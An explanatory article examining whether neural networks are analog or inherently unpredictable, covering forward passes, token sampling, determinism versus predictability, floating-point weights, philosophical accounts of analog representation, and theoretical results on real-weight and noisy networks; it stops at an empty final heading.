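# Are neural networks analog or unpredictable by nature? Determinism, floating-point arithmetic and sampling

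## What a neural network computes, and what "deterministic" and "predictable" mean

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function built from many simple units called artificial neurons, which are loosely modelled on nerve cells. Each neuron takes in several numbers and outputs one. Frank Rosenblatt built an early network, the perceptron, as a physical machine in the late 1950s, but almost all of today's networks are software running on digital chips. They are used to recognise faces, help control machinery and, in large language models, write text. Some writers, including the historian of technology George Dyson, hold that such networks behave as analog systems and therefore can't be predicted or controlled by programming. Judging that claim requires some understanding of the arithmetic and of four adjectives that people often use interchangeably.

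### Weights, activations and the forward pass

Each connection into a neuron has a number called its weight. The neuron multiplies each incoming number by the weight on its connection, adds up the products, adds a constant called the bias, and applies a simple rule to the total. A common rule keeps positive totals and replaces negative ones with zero. The result is the neuron's activation, which goes to the next layer of neurons.

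A network with two inputs, two neurons in a middle layer and two outputs is small enough to calculate by hand. The outputs could stand for "cat" and "dog". In this example, the inputs are 2 and 1.

- Middle neuron 1 has weights 0.5 and −1 and bias 0.5. Its total is 0.5 × 2 − 1 × 1 + 0.5 = 0.5, so its activation is 0.5.
- Middle neuron 2 has weights −1 and 0.5 and bias 0. Its total is −1 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = −1.5, which the rule turns into 0.
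- The output "cat" has weights 2 and 1 and bias 0. Its score is 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0 = 1.
- The output "dog" has weights −1 and 3 and bias 1. Its score is −1 × 0.5 + 3 × 0 + 1 = 0.5.

"Cat" has the higher score, so it is the network's answer. Running the arithmetic once, from input to output scores, is called a forward pass. If the inputs are swapped to 1 and 2, both middle activations are zero, "cat" scores 0 and "dog" scores 1, so the answer changes to "dog". The network's twelve weights and biases determine its scores for any input, and anyone who does the arithmetic by hand will get the same scores.

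In practice, a training program sets the twelve numbers. It starts from arbitrary values, compares the outputs with a set of examples, and repeatedly shifts each weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. The finished weights can be inspected, but a person can learn very little from reading them. Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains* gives −0.180, −0.080 and 0.191 as samples, and notes that even a specialist would struggle to work out from such weights what the model was trained to do. This may partly be a human limitation. The same article reports a claim by Rikiya Takehi of MIT and his collaborators that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI language model, identified from the weights alone that another network was trained to play the video game Pong. The claim comes from a blog post, and the models it covers are thousands of times smaller than Astra.

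### From scores to sentences

A language model does the same kind of arithmetic on a much larger scale. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two models whose weights anyone can download. The larger has 116.8 billion parameters (the weights and biases) in 36 layers, stored in a 60.8-gibibyte file. It uses only about 5.1 billion of them for any one piece of text. In each layer, a scoring step ranks 128 groups of neurons, called experts, and passes the numbers on to the top four. This ranking is also arithmetic, so the same input numbers lead to the same four experts.

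Text goes in and comes out in tokens, each of them a word or part of a word. The gpt-oss models have a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens, and generation runs in a loop:

1. The program cuts the text so far into tokens and looks up a list of numbers for each one.
2. A forward pass computes a logit, a raw score, for every one of the 201,088 tokens that could come next.
3. A selection rule picks one token.
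4. The program adds that token to the end of the text and runs the next forward pass on the longer text, until the selection rule picks a token that marks the end or the answer reaches a length limit.

Suppose the text is "The cat sat on the", and the three highest logits (invented here) are 5.1 for "mat", 4.2 for "floor" and 2.0 for "roof". The simplest selection rule is greedy decoding, which always takes the highest score, in this case "mat". Chat services commonly draw at random instead, with higher-scoring words more likely to be drawn. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours those words. Of the four steps, only the third involves chance by design, and only when whoever runs the model has chosen random selection.

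This loop is called autoregressive because each output becomes part of the next input. It can run for a long time. OpenAI found that the smaller gpt-oss model used an average of more than 20,000 tokens of written reasoning per problem on the AIME, an American mathematics contest. If the selection rule picks "floor" where it might have picked "mat", every later forward pass starts from a different text.

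### What changes while a model answers

In an ordinary deployed model, the weights stay the same throughout an answer and from one user to the next, while the input text changes. The model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, which for gpt-oss-120b is up to 131,072 tokens. A chatbot can greet a user by name in the tenth message because the program feeds the earlier messages back in along with the new one, without storing anything in the weights.

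*Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) describes the problem this causes for AI agents, which are language models set up to carry out tasks with software tools. An agent that works out a difficult customer request today starts from zero when the same request arrives tomorrow. The paper's remedy, a product of its authors' employer, stores short written rules outside the model, and the agent searches them and reads what it finds as further text. Over four attempts at each of 97 simulated banking tasks, with corrections after failures, the success rate of Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 24.8% to 39.7% without any change to its weights. An agent's behaviour can therefore change considerably while the network stays the same, and a user who cannot see the stored rules may well conclude that the network has changed.

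Moving such lessons into the weights remains a research problem. Behrouz, Hashemi and Mirrokni argue in *Language Models Need Sleep* (2026) that existing models cannot effectively turn what they pick up from the context window into lasting knowledge. In November 2026, Jiajun Fan, Ge Liu and colleagues reported an exception in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026). A model with 27 billion weights edited some of them without a training run, and its accuracy on 490 unseen maths problems rose from 57.2% to 63.8%. According to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), this was the best of eight reported sessions, the model withdrew its edit in five of them, and the work had not been peer reviewed or independently replicated at the time. The model made its edits in dedicated sessions with a programming workspace, not while answering customers. Even a model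 that edited itself all day would compute a fixed function between edits, and a record of the edits would show which function it was computing at any given time.

### Four properties

A process is **deterministic** if it gives the same output, bit for bit, whenever the complete input and the machine's state are the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* applies the word to a whole world, which is deterministic if its state at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes everything that follows. For a computer program, the laws are the instructions and the state is the contents of memory, so determinism is far easier to check.

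Whether a system is deterministic under this definition depends on what its "complete" input includes. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an engineering essay from the AI company Thinking Machines, shows why this matters. A server that runs a language model processes many people's requests together. Given exactly the same set of requests, its forward pass produces exactly the same numbers, so an engineer can correctly call it deterministic. But a user who sends the same prompt twice can get two different answers, because the other requests on the server affect the numbers and aren't part of that user's prompt. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) traces many disagreements over determinism to this choice of what counts as input. It also repeats a distinction from high-performance computing between identical final results and identical results at every step. The definition used here requires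 only identical final results.

The user in this example lacks a **reproducible** result, meaning one that stays the same when the user repeats everything they control. Reproducibility therefore depends on who is trying to repeat the result. The server's operator could record and replay the whole set of requests, and so may be able to reproduce a result that the user cannot.

A **stable** process changes its output only a little when its input changes a little. A network's answer can be unstable even where its scores are stable. In the hand-worked network, if the second input stays at 1 and the first rises from 1.66 to 1.67, the score for "cat" rises from 0.66 to 0.67 and the score for "dog" falls from 0.67 to 0.665. These small changes flip the answer from dog to cat. Determinism does not guarantee stability either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on chaos concerns deterministic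 systems that are sensitive to even the tiniest changes in their starting conditions.

A system is **predictable** if someone can forecast its output correctly, exactly or statistically, without running it on the input in question. In 1820, Pierre-Simon Laplace conflated this with determinism when he imagined an intelligence that knew every force and position in nature and could therefore know all of the past and future with certainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that, for finite agents, the two notions are "simply not logically connected at all". It argues that no intelligence within a world like ours could have the computing power for Laplace's task, and that studies of chaos suggest even a small, well-defined part of the world may be impossible for any reasonable finite agent to predict. Conversely, parts of a world without determinism could be highly predictable.

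A computer program is an easier case than the universe, because its state is finite and an engineer can copy it and run the copy. But running the copy only repeats the computation for one input and doesn't let the engineer predict the output for the next. There are also too many inputs to try them all. A vocabulary of 201,088 tokens allows about 40 billion prompts of just two tokens.

A program can be deterministic without being predictable in practice. A pseudorandom generator, for example, turns a starting number, called the seed, into a sequence that looks random. A simple version multiplies the current number by 5, adds 3 and keeps the remainder after division by 16. Seed 7 always gives 6, 1, 8, 11 and so on, while seed 8 gives 11, 10, 5, 12. Anyone who knows the rule can predict the rest of the sequence from one output, because each output is also the next starting point. Generators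 built for cryptography keep a hidden state far too large to guess, so someone without the seed cannot in practice predict the next number, even though every step is deterministic.

With a fair die, by contrast, nobody can predict the next throw with better than a one-in-six chance of being right, but the average of 1,000 throws will fall between about 3.39 and 3.61 roughly 95% of the time.

| Everyday example | Deterministic | Reproducible by the user | Stable | Predictable |
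|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pocket calculator adding two numbers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Combination lock | Yes | Yes | No: one wrong digit keeps it shut | Yes, to anyone who knows the combination |
| Card game on a phone that shuffles from a secure, hidden seed | Yes | Only with the seed | No: the next seed gives an unrelated deal | Not card by card without the seed |
| Route planner using live traffic | Yes, given all the traffic data | No: the same trip may get another route an hour later | Usually | Roughly |
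| Fair die, treated as pure chance | No | No | Does not apply | The average, but no single throw |

An unstable system can still be predictable, though people often take instability as proof of unpredictability. One wrong digit keeps a combination lock from opening, but an owner who knows the combination can predict exactly what the lock will do.

### The question, and where variation comes from

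The claim that neural networks are analog and therefore unpredictable raises two separate questions. The first is whether a neural network is analog at all. Analog computation represents numbers with physical quantities, such as voltages, that vary with them (accounts differ on whether the quantities must be continuous). Digital computation uses discrete symbols, such as bits, that the machine restores to exact values at each step. The second question is whether a neural network is unpredictable by nature, meaning that its output could not be predicted even with full knowledge of its weights and input. Answering yes to one question would not settle the other. A slide rule is analog, because it represents numbers as lengths, yet its user knows roughly what it will read before moving it, while a cryptographic generator is digital, yet observers can't feasibly predict its output.

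Language models give varying and sometimes surprising answers, and there are three main possible causes. With sampling, the software deliberately draws the next token at random instead of taking the one with the highest score. On shared servers, the number of requests batched together can change the order in which the chip adds rounded numbers, which can change the logits for a user's prompt. The network may also be sensitive to its input, so that a small change in a prompt's wording leads to a different answer even when every step of the computation is fixed.

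## The claim that neural networks are analog

George Dyson has argued since 2015 that the most powerful computing systems are turning analog. In *The Third Law*, Dyson (2019) associates digital computing with integers, strings of bits, deterministic logic and time divided into discrete steps. He associates analog computing with real numbers, continuous functions and "nondeterministic logic". His example is finding the middle of a road. The digital method is to measure the width to the nearest centimetre, say, and divide by two. The analog method is to stretch a string across the road and fold it in half. The string's length represents the road's width, so the width doesn't have to be written as a number.

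Dyson does not think the line between analog and digital is sharp. He observes that a tree responds continuously to its surroundings but also records a count of years in its rings.

### Dyson's argument

A digital computer follows a program, which a programmer can read to learn what the machine will do at each step. In analog computing, according to Dyson, the complexity lies in the network's topology, the pattern of connections between its parts, and there is no code to read. His main example is the nervous system, which learns to control a body without anyone having programmed it. He also says that analog computing tolerates errors, whereas digital computing can't tolerate a wrong bit and so depends on error correction at every step.

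Both points apply to software on ordinary chips only if an analog process can run on digital hardware. Engineers built the first electronic digital computers out of vacuum tubes, which are analog components, and Dyson thinks the reverse is now happening. In *Analog...The Revolution That Dares Not Speak Its Name*, his 2015 contribution to the website Edge, he suggests that machines that truly think may be analog devices running as higher-level processes on digital components. Such a process depends on how frequently signals pass along each connection, and no single bit matters much. One of his examples is a live traffic map. Drivers report their speed and position in exchange for the map, which changes where they drive, so the system steers traffic without central control. In *AI That Evolves in the Wild*, Dyson adds that people are building analog computers of this sort on a very large scale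 without anyone organising it.

His examples are mostly large systems of machines and people. He is more cautious about neural networks than some who share his conclusion. He concedes that computer scientists' neural networks have mostly been simulations run on digital computers, and he looks to new kinds of chip to change that. Today's language models also run on digital computers, so calling them analog relies on his argument about higher-level processes.

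Dyson's pairing of analog computing with nondeterministic logic doesn't fit the analog computers that engineers built. Maley (2020), in *Analog Computation and Representation*, works through a textbook example of an electronic circuit that calculates the motion of a weight on a spring. The equation is *x″* = −80 − 3*x′* − 16*x*, where *x* is the weight's position, *x′* is its velocity and *x″* is its acceleration. The three terms on the right come from an outside force, friction and the spring. The engineer wires together an adder, two integrators, an inverter and two components that multiply by a constant. A voltage that represents *x* starts at 2 volts, swings back and forth a few times and settles. It must settle at −5, where the spring balances the outside force (16 × −5 = −80). Electrical noise will make two runs differ slightly, but the machine's logic is an equation with exactly one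 solution for each starting point.

A laptop can solve the same equation in steps of a hundredth of a second. Starting from position 2 and velocity −0.64, the simplest method gives position 1.9936 and velocity −1.7408 after one step, and a second run gives the same digits. The laptop is digitally simulating an analog computer. Similarly, a program that runs a neural network digitally approximates the continuous mathematics in a textbook on neural networks.

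Someone sympathetic to Dyson could reply that "only a simulation" is a weak objection when the thing simulated is a computation, because a simulated calculator really does add, even though a simulated storm produces no rain. That reply is fair, so calling something a simulation doesn't settle whether a neural network is analog. The answer depends on how the machine represents its numbers, a question philosophers have argued over since the 1960s.

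### What makes a representation analog

Nelson Goodman gave the first detailed philosophical account of analog and digital systems in *Languages of Art*, a 1968 book on symbols. He held that an analog system is dense: between any two of its marks there could be a third that stands for a number in between. The height of mercury in a thermometer with no scale is an example. However finely someone measures the column, there are many heights they can't tell apart. A digital system is differentiated, which means that one can in principle tell exactly which mark one is looking at and which number it stands for. A display that can read 20.1 or 20.2, but nothing in between, is differentiated.

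The philosopher David Lewis replied to Goodman with two counterexamples in *Analog and Digital* (1971). The first is an analog computer that takes its inputs as electrical resistances, so that 137 ohms stands for 137. The operator might set the resistance by sliding a contact along a wire, or by turning a switch that adds one-ohm resistors one at a time. With the switch, the resistance can't take a value between 137 and 138 ohms, so Goodman would have to call the representation digital. Lewis thinks it is plainly the same analog computer in both cases.

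His second device multiplies by draining containers. To multiply 5 by 17, a person puts 5 grams of material in one container and 17 grams in another. The first empties at one gram per second, which takes 5 seconds. During that time, a large reservoir drains into a fourth container at 17 grams per second, a rate set by the amount in the second container, and so delivers 85 grams. The device works the same way with water or one-gram metal pellets, although the pellets can represent only whole numbers.

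Lewis also saw that analog representation can't be defined just as representation by physical quantities, because digital machines use physical quantities too. He imagines 36 pairs of wires in which a positive voltage means 1 and a negative voltage means 0. Together they represent a binary number, which is, strictly speaking, a physical quantity that one could calculate from the voltages. He therefore restricts analog representation to quantities that are basic or nearly basic in physics, such as resistance, voltage or mass, including their rounded-off versions. Digital representation instead uses the many combinations of a few parts that each have only a few possible values. A car's mechanical odometer is digital in this sense because it combines several wheels with ten positions each.

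Corey Maley, a philosopher who works on computation, developed this into a more exact test. He had already argued in a draft, *Analog and Digital, Continuous and Discrete* (2009), that smooth versus stepwise variation is the wrong way to distinguish analog from digital. Under his 2020 definition, a representation is analog if the amount of some physical property specifies the quantity it stands for and is a monotonic function of that quantity, meaning that the property never reverses direction as the quantity grows. The definition also includes a resolution, *r*. If two readings differ by at least *r*, the quantities they represent must differ in the corresponding order, but the quantity may change by less than *r* without changing the reading. The second hand of a ticking watch meets this definition with a resolution of one second, because its angle grows as time passes but stays fixed between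 ticks.

By John Haugeland's 1981 definition, which Lavagnino adopts in *Digital and Analog Texts*, a digital device uses a closed set of distinct tokens that it can read, write and copy perfectly. An analog device works with a continuous range and can copy only approximately. A photocopy of a photocopy gets worse, while the thousandth copy of a computer file is as good as the first. Haugeland called digital "a mundane engineering notion", meaning a practical way to cope with noise and drift.

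The ticking watch is analog under Maley's definition, but Goodman and Haugeland would class it as digital because its hand has sixty distinct positions, so anyone can read it exactly and set a second watch to match. In support of his view, Maley notes that engineers in the 1950s deliberately put stepped parts into their analog computers, including a rotating switch that jumped from one fixed voltage to the next. He also cites one of those engineers, George Philbrick, who complained in 1961 that people were wrong to call only continuous methods analog. Schonbein (2014), in *Varieties of Analog and Digital Representation*, defends the older view, arguing that it follows from the theory of computation and explains how engineers design circuits. He suggests that other fields, such as the psychology of mental imagery, have come to use the same words in different senses.

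Philosophers haven't resolved this dispute, but whether language models are analog doesn't depend on it. A representation that isn't continuous and doesn't rise and fall with what it represents fails both sides' tests for being analog. It isn't necessarily digital, since both Lewis and Maley hold that some representations are neither. Whether the numbers inside a language model are digital is therefore a separate question, and the answer depends first of all on the chip.

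### How a chip turns voltages into bits

Computer chips run on voltages, which vary continuously. Present-day computers represent bits with high and low voltages and need circuitry to keep the two apart, which engineers call signal restoration. People often say that bits naturally have two values because a switch is either on or off, a simplification Lavagnino calls flatly wrong about these computers.

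Suppose that on a certain chip 0.8 volts stands for 1 and 0 volts stands for 0. (These voltages are invented, but the principle is general.) The designers make the circuit treat anything above 0.5 volts as a 1 and anything below 0.3 volts as a 0, and they ensure that a settled signal never rests in between. If noise then pulls a 1 down from 0.8 to 0.7 volts, the circuit still treats it as a 1.

1. The signal reaches an inverter, a small circuit that turns 1 into 0 and 0 into 1. At 0.7 volts, the signal still counts as a 1.
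2. The inverter does not pass the incoming voltage along. It uses it to operate switches that connect its output either to the power supply or to ground. Here it connects the output to ground, and the result is about 0.01 volts.
3. A second inverter reads this as a 0 and connects its own output to the power supply, which gives about 0.799 volts.

The error has shrunk from 0.1 volts to 0.001 volts. A clock signal also controls when the circuits read their inputs, so the voltages have time to settle first.

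An analog circuit has no such step because it cannot distinguish noise from signal. A voltage of 0.7 may be the correct output of the previous part. If 100 parts in a row each add an independent random error of about 0.01 volts, the typical error at the end is 0.1 volts, since the total grows with the square root of the number of errors. Schonbein takes Haugeland to hold that technical progress can never entirely remove error from an analog device. Dyson is right that analog computing tolerates errors, but it does so because it cannot eliminate them, and its engineers worked hard to keep them small. Maley quotes one of these engineers, writing in 1963, who preferred a true switch to a smooth approximation because the approximation's small error would have made the result drift.

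Signal restoration also connects Lewis's definition with engineering practice. Lewis requires the physical quantity underlying a digital representation to stay away from the points where one value turns into the next, and the gap between 0.3 and 0.5 volts meets that requirement. The voltage is still continuous, and a different instrument could measure the differences that the computer ignores. Lavagnino cites the computer scientist Peter Gutmann's example of magnetic disks, where writing a 1 over an old 0 leaves a signal of roughly 0.95 and writing a 1 over an old 1 leaves roughly 1.05. The disk's circuits read both as 1, but a laboratory with special equipment might be able to work out the old value.

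Restoration fails when a high-energy particle or a worn or badly made transistor pushes a voltage to the wrong side of the gap, because the next circuit then restores it to the wrong value. Memory chips in large computers store extra check bits that catch most such flips. An error inside an arithmetic circuit is harder to notice because a wrong sum is still a valid number. Engineers call it silent data corruption when the machine carries on without reporting such an error.

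Companies that train large models see silent data corruption regularly because they use so many chips. In its 2023 technical report on the first Gemini models, Google expected such errors to affect training every week or two. In its 2024 report on Llama 3, Meta attributed six of 419 unexpected interruptions to silent data corruption during 54 days of training on about 16,000 graphics processors. That is one every nine days for the whole cluster, or roughly one every 400 years for a single processor. The real rate may well be higher, since the count leaves out undetected errors.

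A real chip is not perfectly deterministic, because a stray particle can change a result even when the program and its input stay the same. But such faults are too rare to explain why a chatbot words its answer differently on two consecutive tries. Google's engineers found their faulty chips by repeating the same calculation and comparing the results, which only works if healthy hardware is deterministic and gives the same answer bit for bit.

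### A language model at four levels

The same network can be described as a set of voltages, a string of bits, a list of numbers or a function that turns text into scores. The table applies the philosophers' tests to each description. It groups Lewis and Maley together because both look for a physical quantity that varies with the number.

| Level | Goodman: could there always be a value in between? | Lewis and Maley: does a simple physical quantity track the number? | Haugeland: can the machine copy it exactly? |
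|---|---|---|---|
| Transistor voltages | Yes for the raw voltage; no for the two ranges that the circuit distinguishes | Only for a single bit | Not the voltage, only the bit it stands for |
| Bits | No | No, once several bits make up a number | Yes |
| Floating-point numbers | No | No | Yes |
| Learned function | Yes in the mathematical formula; no in the program that runs | No | Yes, by copying the weights |

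The claim that neural networks are analog has a little truth at the level of voltages. Voltage is continuous, and on a single wire a higher voltage represents a larger digit. But the same is true in a pocket calculator. If continuous voltages made a neural network analog, every digital computer would be analog too, and the word would no longer distinguish one kind of computer from another.

A single weight shows what happens one level up. One of the sample weights quoted earlier was 0.191. Many programs store weights in a 16-bit floating-point format called bfloat16, which has one bit for the sign, eight for an exponent (a power of two) and seven for the remaining digits. Between 0.125 and 0.25 this format has steps of exactly 1/1024, and 0.191 falls between two of them. The program stores the nearest available value, which is the middle row here:

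| Value | As a fraction | Sign, exponent and digits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1904296875 | 195/1024 | 0 01111100 1000011 |
| 0.19140625 | 196/1024 | 0 01111100 1000100 |
| 0.1923828125 | 197/1024 | 0 01111100 1000101 |

No weight in this format can lie between neighbouring rows, so the representation isn't dense in Goodman's sense. Other models use coarser steps. The file for the larger gpt-oss model has about four and a half bits per parameter, and four bits can distinguish only 16 values.

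The stored weight also fails Maley's test, for a different reason. The physical size of a change on the chip has no steady relation to the size of the change in the weight. Going up from 196 to 197 changes one bit, while going down from 196 to 195 changes three. No voltage rises or falls slightly to match the change in the weight in either case. If a fault flipped the first bit of the exponent, that one change would turn 0.19 into about 6.5 × 10³⁷.

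Larger positive weights have bit patterns that come later in binary order, but this does not make the sixteen bits an analog representation of the weight. Maley discusses a parallel case in *Structural Representation is Analog Representation*. Imagine a thermometer whose column stands at 12 centimetres for 0°C, 44 for 1°C and 5 for 2°C. Someone could invent an ordering in which 12 comes before 44 and 44 before 5, so that the order of the heights matched the order of the temperatures. The match would come entirely from the invented ordering, and Maley says that the result is certainly not an analog representation. Binary order is a useful and well-established convention, but it is also an ordering of patterns, and no physical amount increases along it. Like Lewis's 36 pairs of wires, the weight also passes his test for digital representation, because its value depends by arithmetic on several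 parts with two possible values each.

The analog claim is strongest when applied to the learned function. In the small network worked out by hand earlier, the first middle neuron had an activation of 0.5 when the inputs were 2 and 1. If the first input rises to 2.2, the activation rises to 0.6, and at 2.4 it is 0.7. The activation rises gradually with the input, much as the liquid in a thermometer rises with temperature. A large model might likewise have an internal number that grows as a passage becomes more formal or angrier. Maley counts some nerve cells as analog because they fire faster when a stimulus is stronger, and their resemblance to artificial neurons is not superficial.

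Nerve cells and artificial neurons differ in what physically carries the signal. A nerve cell's firing rate is a physical quantity, with more pulses per second for a stronger stimulus. An artificial neuron's activation is a number that the chip stores as a pattern of bits, and the pattern for 0.7 is not physically larger than the pattern for 0.6. In *The Physicality of Representation*, Maley (2021) argues that how an analog system represents something can't be separated from how it is physically built. The two can be separated in a language model, since an engineer can move the same weights from a graphics processor to a laptop, and a person with enough time could do the same arithmetic with pencil and paper.

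Dyson's examples meet this test better than language models do. The number of phones reporting from a stretch of road each minute is a physical rate that rises with the number of cars. In Maley's sense, it is an analog representation of traffic, even though phones come in whole numbers, like Lewis's pellets. So Dyson may well be right that a network of digital machines can carry analog signals at a higher level. An ordinary forward pass contains no comparable rate, because it computes each activation once, as a binary number, and sends it to the next layer.

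### What remains of the claim

The claim that language models represent numbers in analog form is false on all four accounts. This conclusion does not cover the idealised networks with unlimited-precision weights in the theorems of the computer scientist Hava Siegelmann, or networks on chips that hold their weights as physical quantities.

A weaker version of the claim, about the character of the learned function, is correct. Nobody writes that function line by line. The program that runs a language model is short compared with the weights, and a programmer who reads it can learn how the multiplications proceed but very little about what text the model will produce. Dyson is right that the complexity isn't in the code, but his phrase about topology needs some adjustment. The wiring of a language model is quite regular, with layers that follow the same plan, and training leaves it unchanged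 while adjusting the strength of the connections.

The learned function also tolerates small errors in its numbers. If the weight of 0.5 on the first input of the hand-worked network becomes 0.51, the score for "cat" goes from 1 to 1.04 and the score for "dog" from 0.5 to 0.48, so the answer is still "cat". Engineers rely on this tolerance when they round weights to a few bits. It does not extend to large changes, such as a flipped exponent bit. The network can work with approximate weights partly because the digital hardware stores those weights exactly.

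Error tolerance is not unique to analog machines. The mathematician John von Neumann compared computers and brains in a book published after his death. Lavagnino recounts that von Neumann found both analog and digital processes in the brain, but went on to conclude that it works statistically and is highly reliable even though its parts are imprecise. "Statistical" describes a language model better than "analog" does, because many imprecise weights contribute to each score and an error in one usually makes little difference.

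The computation is still deterministic. The hand-worked network responds gradually and tolerates a small change in a weight, but the same inputs always produce the same scores. This is also true of a far larger network, even though nobody wrote its function by hand.

Dyson has another argument for nondeterminism that doesn't depend on the word "analog". His Edge answer describes nondeterministic networks of deterministic machines. Such networks are easy to find if one considers only the individual machine and its program. The traffic map, for example, depends on which driver's report arrives first, and no single computer's program determines that. But the arrival times and the drivers' decisions are part of the system's complete input, just as other people's requests are on a shared language-model server. Given a full record of that input, the same programs would draw the same map.

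## Networks with real-number weights and networks on analog chips

A neural network can be analog in theory, as a mathematical model whose weights are real numbers with unlimited digits, or in hardware, as a chip whose weights are electrical conductances. Some of the theoretical networks can solve problems that no computer program can solve, which is probably the strongest mathematical support for the idea that neural networks escape programmed control. The chips do the more modest job of multiplying and adding with little energy, and they make small errors that differ from one run to the next.

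### How a few neurons can hold an unlimited memory

In the early 1990s, Hava Siegelmann and the mathematician Eduardo Sontag studied recurrent networks, in which the neurons' outputs feed back into the network at the next time step. Their networks have a fixed number of neurons and fixed weights. Each neuron updates its activation *x* by the rule

*xᵢ*(*t* + 1) = σ(Σ *aᵢⱼxⱼ*(*t*) + Σ *bᵢⱼuⱼ*(*t*) + *cᵢ*)

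In this deterministic rule, the *x*s on the right are the activations one step earlier, the *u*s are input bits, *a* and *b* are weights and *c* is a bias. The function σ turns negative totals into 0 and totals above 1 into 1, and leaves totals in between unchanged.

What such a network can compute depends on its weights. Siegelmann and Sontag (1992) proved in *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets* that networks with rational weights (fractions such as 3/4) can compute anything a Turing machine can. A Turing machine is Alan Turing's model of a computer with a fixed program and an unlimited tape for notes, and it can compute anything a digital program could with enough time and memory. About 1,000 neurons are enough for a network to run any program. Siegelmann reports in *Neural and Super-Turing Computing* that a later count reduced this number to 886.

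A fixed set of neurons can replace an unlimited tape because one activation can store any number of digits. The proof writes a list of bits as a fraction in base 4, using the digit 1 for a 0 and the digit 3 for a 1. The list 1, 0, 1 becomes 3/4 + 1/16 + 3/64 = 0.859375. The network can then work on the list with the arithmetic that neurons already do:

- To read the first bit, it computes σ(4*q* − 2), where *q* is the stored number. This gives σ(1.4375) = 1, which is correct.
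- To remove that bit, it computes 4*q* − 3, which gives 0.4375, or 1/4 + 3/16. That is the code for the remaining list 0, 1. (If the first bit had been 0, it would have subtracted 1 instead of 3.)
- To put a new 1 at the front, it computes *q*/4 + 3/4.

Lists that start with 0 have values from 1/4 up to 1/2, and lists that start with 1 have values of at least 3/4. The gap between 1/2 and 3/4 serves the same purpose as the gap between high and low voltages on a chip. So although their inventors present these networks as analog, the networks get their memory by treating a continuous quantity as a string of digits.

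### One weight with infinitely many digits

If the weights can be any real numbers, the same kind of network can solve problems that no Turing machine can. Suppose we number all possible computer programs and build a weight whose *n*th digit is 3 if program *n* eventually stops and 1 if it runs forever. Turing proved that no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it eventually stops. A network with this weight can do so by removing the first *n* − 1 digits and reading the next one. It doesn't need to analyze program *n* because the weight already contains the answer.

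Siegelmann and Sontag (1994) generalized this trick in *Analog Computation via Neural Networks*. For any yes-or-no question about strings of bits, each string length has a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that gives the right answers. They encode the designs of all these circuits in a single weight, written in base 9. An 8 separates one circuit from the next, a 6 starts a layer of gates and a 0 starts a gate. For example, the digits 022242 describe a NOT gate (code 22) that takes the second of three available inputs (code 242). A group of 16 neurons finds the circuit for the length of the current input, and the other neurons simulate it. Every weight except the one that stores the circuits can be rational.

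The network takes time to read a long design, which limits what it can do quickly. In polynomial time, meaning a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, such networks can answer exactly the yes-or-no questions that can be answered by circuits whose size is limited in the same way. These questions form the class P/poly, which includes some that no Turing machine can answer. For every yes-or-no question about strings, there is a network that can answer it in exponential time.

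The extra power comes from the information in the weight. Balcázar, Gavaldà and Siegelmann (1997), in *Computational Power of Neural Networks*, found a hierarchy of networks whose abilities grow with the information content of their weights. This makes the result hard to apply to trained networks. A training program that runs for a finite time on ordinary hardware produces weights with finitely many digits, so it can't produce the weight in the example above. Nobody could write that weight down either, since that would require solving Turing's problem.

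Siegelmann defends real-number weights as an idealisation of nature. She argues that the planets move according to the exact strength of gravity and their exact masses, whether or not anyone can measure those values. This reasonably defends using real numbers in physics, but the network must also read a weight's digits far past the decimal point without disturbing them.

Even with such a weight, the network is deterministic. Siegelmann and Sontag also proved that "linear precision suffices", meaning that in a computation of *T* steps, only a number of bits proportional to *T* can affect the result. A digital computer with that many bits of each weight would get the same answer. No single finite program can do this for inputs of every length, since longer inputs need more bits, but anyone who has the bits can reproduce any particular answer exactly.

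### What limited precision and noise take away

The network that reads circuits out of a weight multiplies the stored number by 9 to move to each next digit, which also multiplies any error by 9. If a physical device holds the weight to within one part in a million, the error exceeds the size of a whole digit after about six digits, and any digits the network reads after that are meaningless. Six base-9 digits are just enough to describe the single NOT gate above.

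Obradovic and Parberry, in *Analog Neural Networks of Limited Precision I*, studied analog networks in which each neuron can take only *k* distinct values. A neuron limited to 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, for example, only has to determine which of five ranges its total input falls into. They proved that such a network is equivalent to a discrete one with *k* values per neuron. Its weights can be whole numbers of limited length, so further digits make no difference to what it computes. A network of ordinary two-valued neurons can compute the same thing with moderately more neurons and a constant factor more time.

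Physical quantities may not come in *k* discrete steps, so Maass and Orponen, in *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations*, left the values continuous and added noise. In their model, random noise shifts the network's state after every step, and the network only has to be right with some fixed probability above one half. They proved that any such network, even with arbitrary real weights and unlimited time, can recognise only what a finite automaton can, which is a machine with a fixed number of states, like a turnstile that is either locked or unlocked. A finite automaton can tell whether a string contains an even number of 1s, but it can't check whether the brackets in an arbitrarily long formula match, because that requires counting without limit.

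The theorem holds for any amount of noise, however small, provided that the noise spreads values fairly smoothly. This is consistent with Siegelmann and Sontag's claim that their networks tolerate small errors, because the error they permit shrinks as the computation gets longer, while physical noise stays about the same size. Siegelmann notes that real-weight networks keep their full power if the only randomness is a neuron that outputs 0 or 1 at random, but she accepts that richer, continuous noise can reduce their power to that of finite automata or less.

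A laptop is also a finite automaton because its memory is finite, though it has an enormous number of states. Noise removes the supposed advantage of analog networks over digital computers, but the networks can still be useful. Maass and Orponen also proved that some analog network can do each task a finite automaton can do, with perfect reliability, as long as the noise never exceeds a certain small limit. When the noise has no such limit, as when it follows a bell curve, engineers can make errors very rare by averaging many noisy neurons, but they can't eliminate errors entirely.

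### Multiplying with voltages and currents

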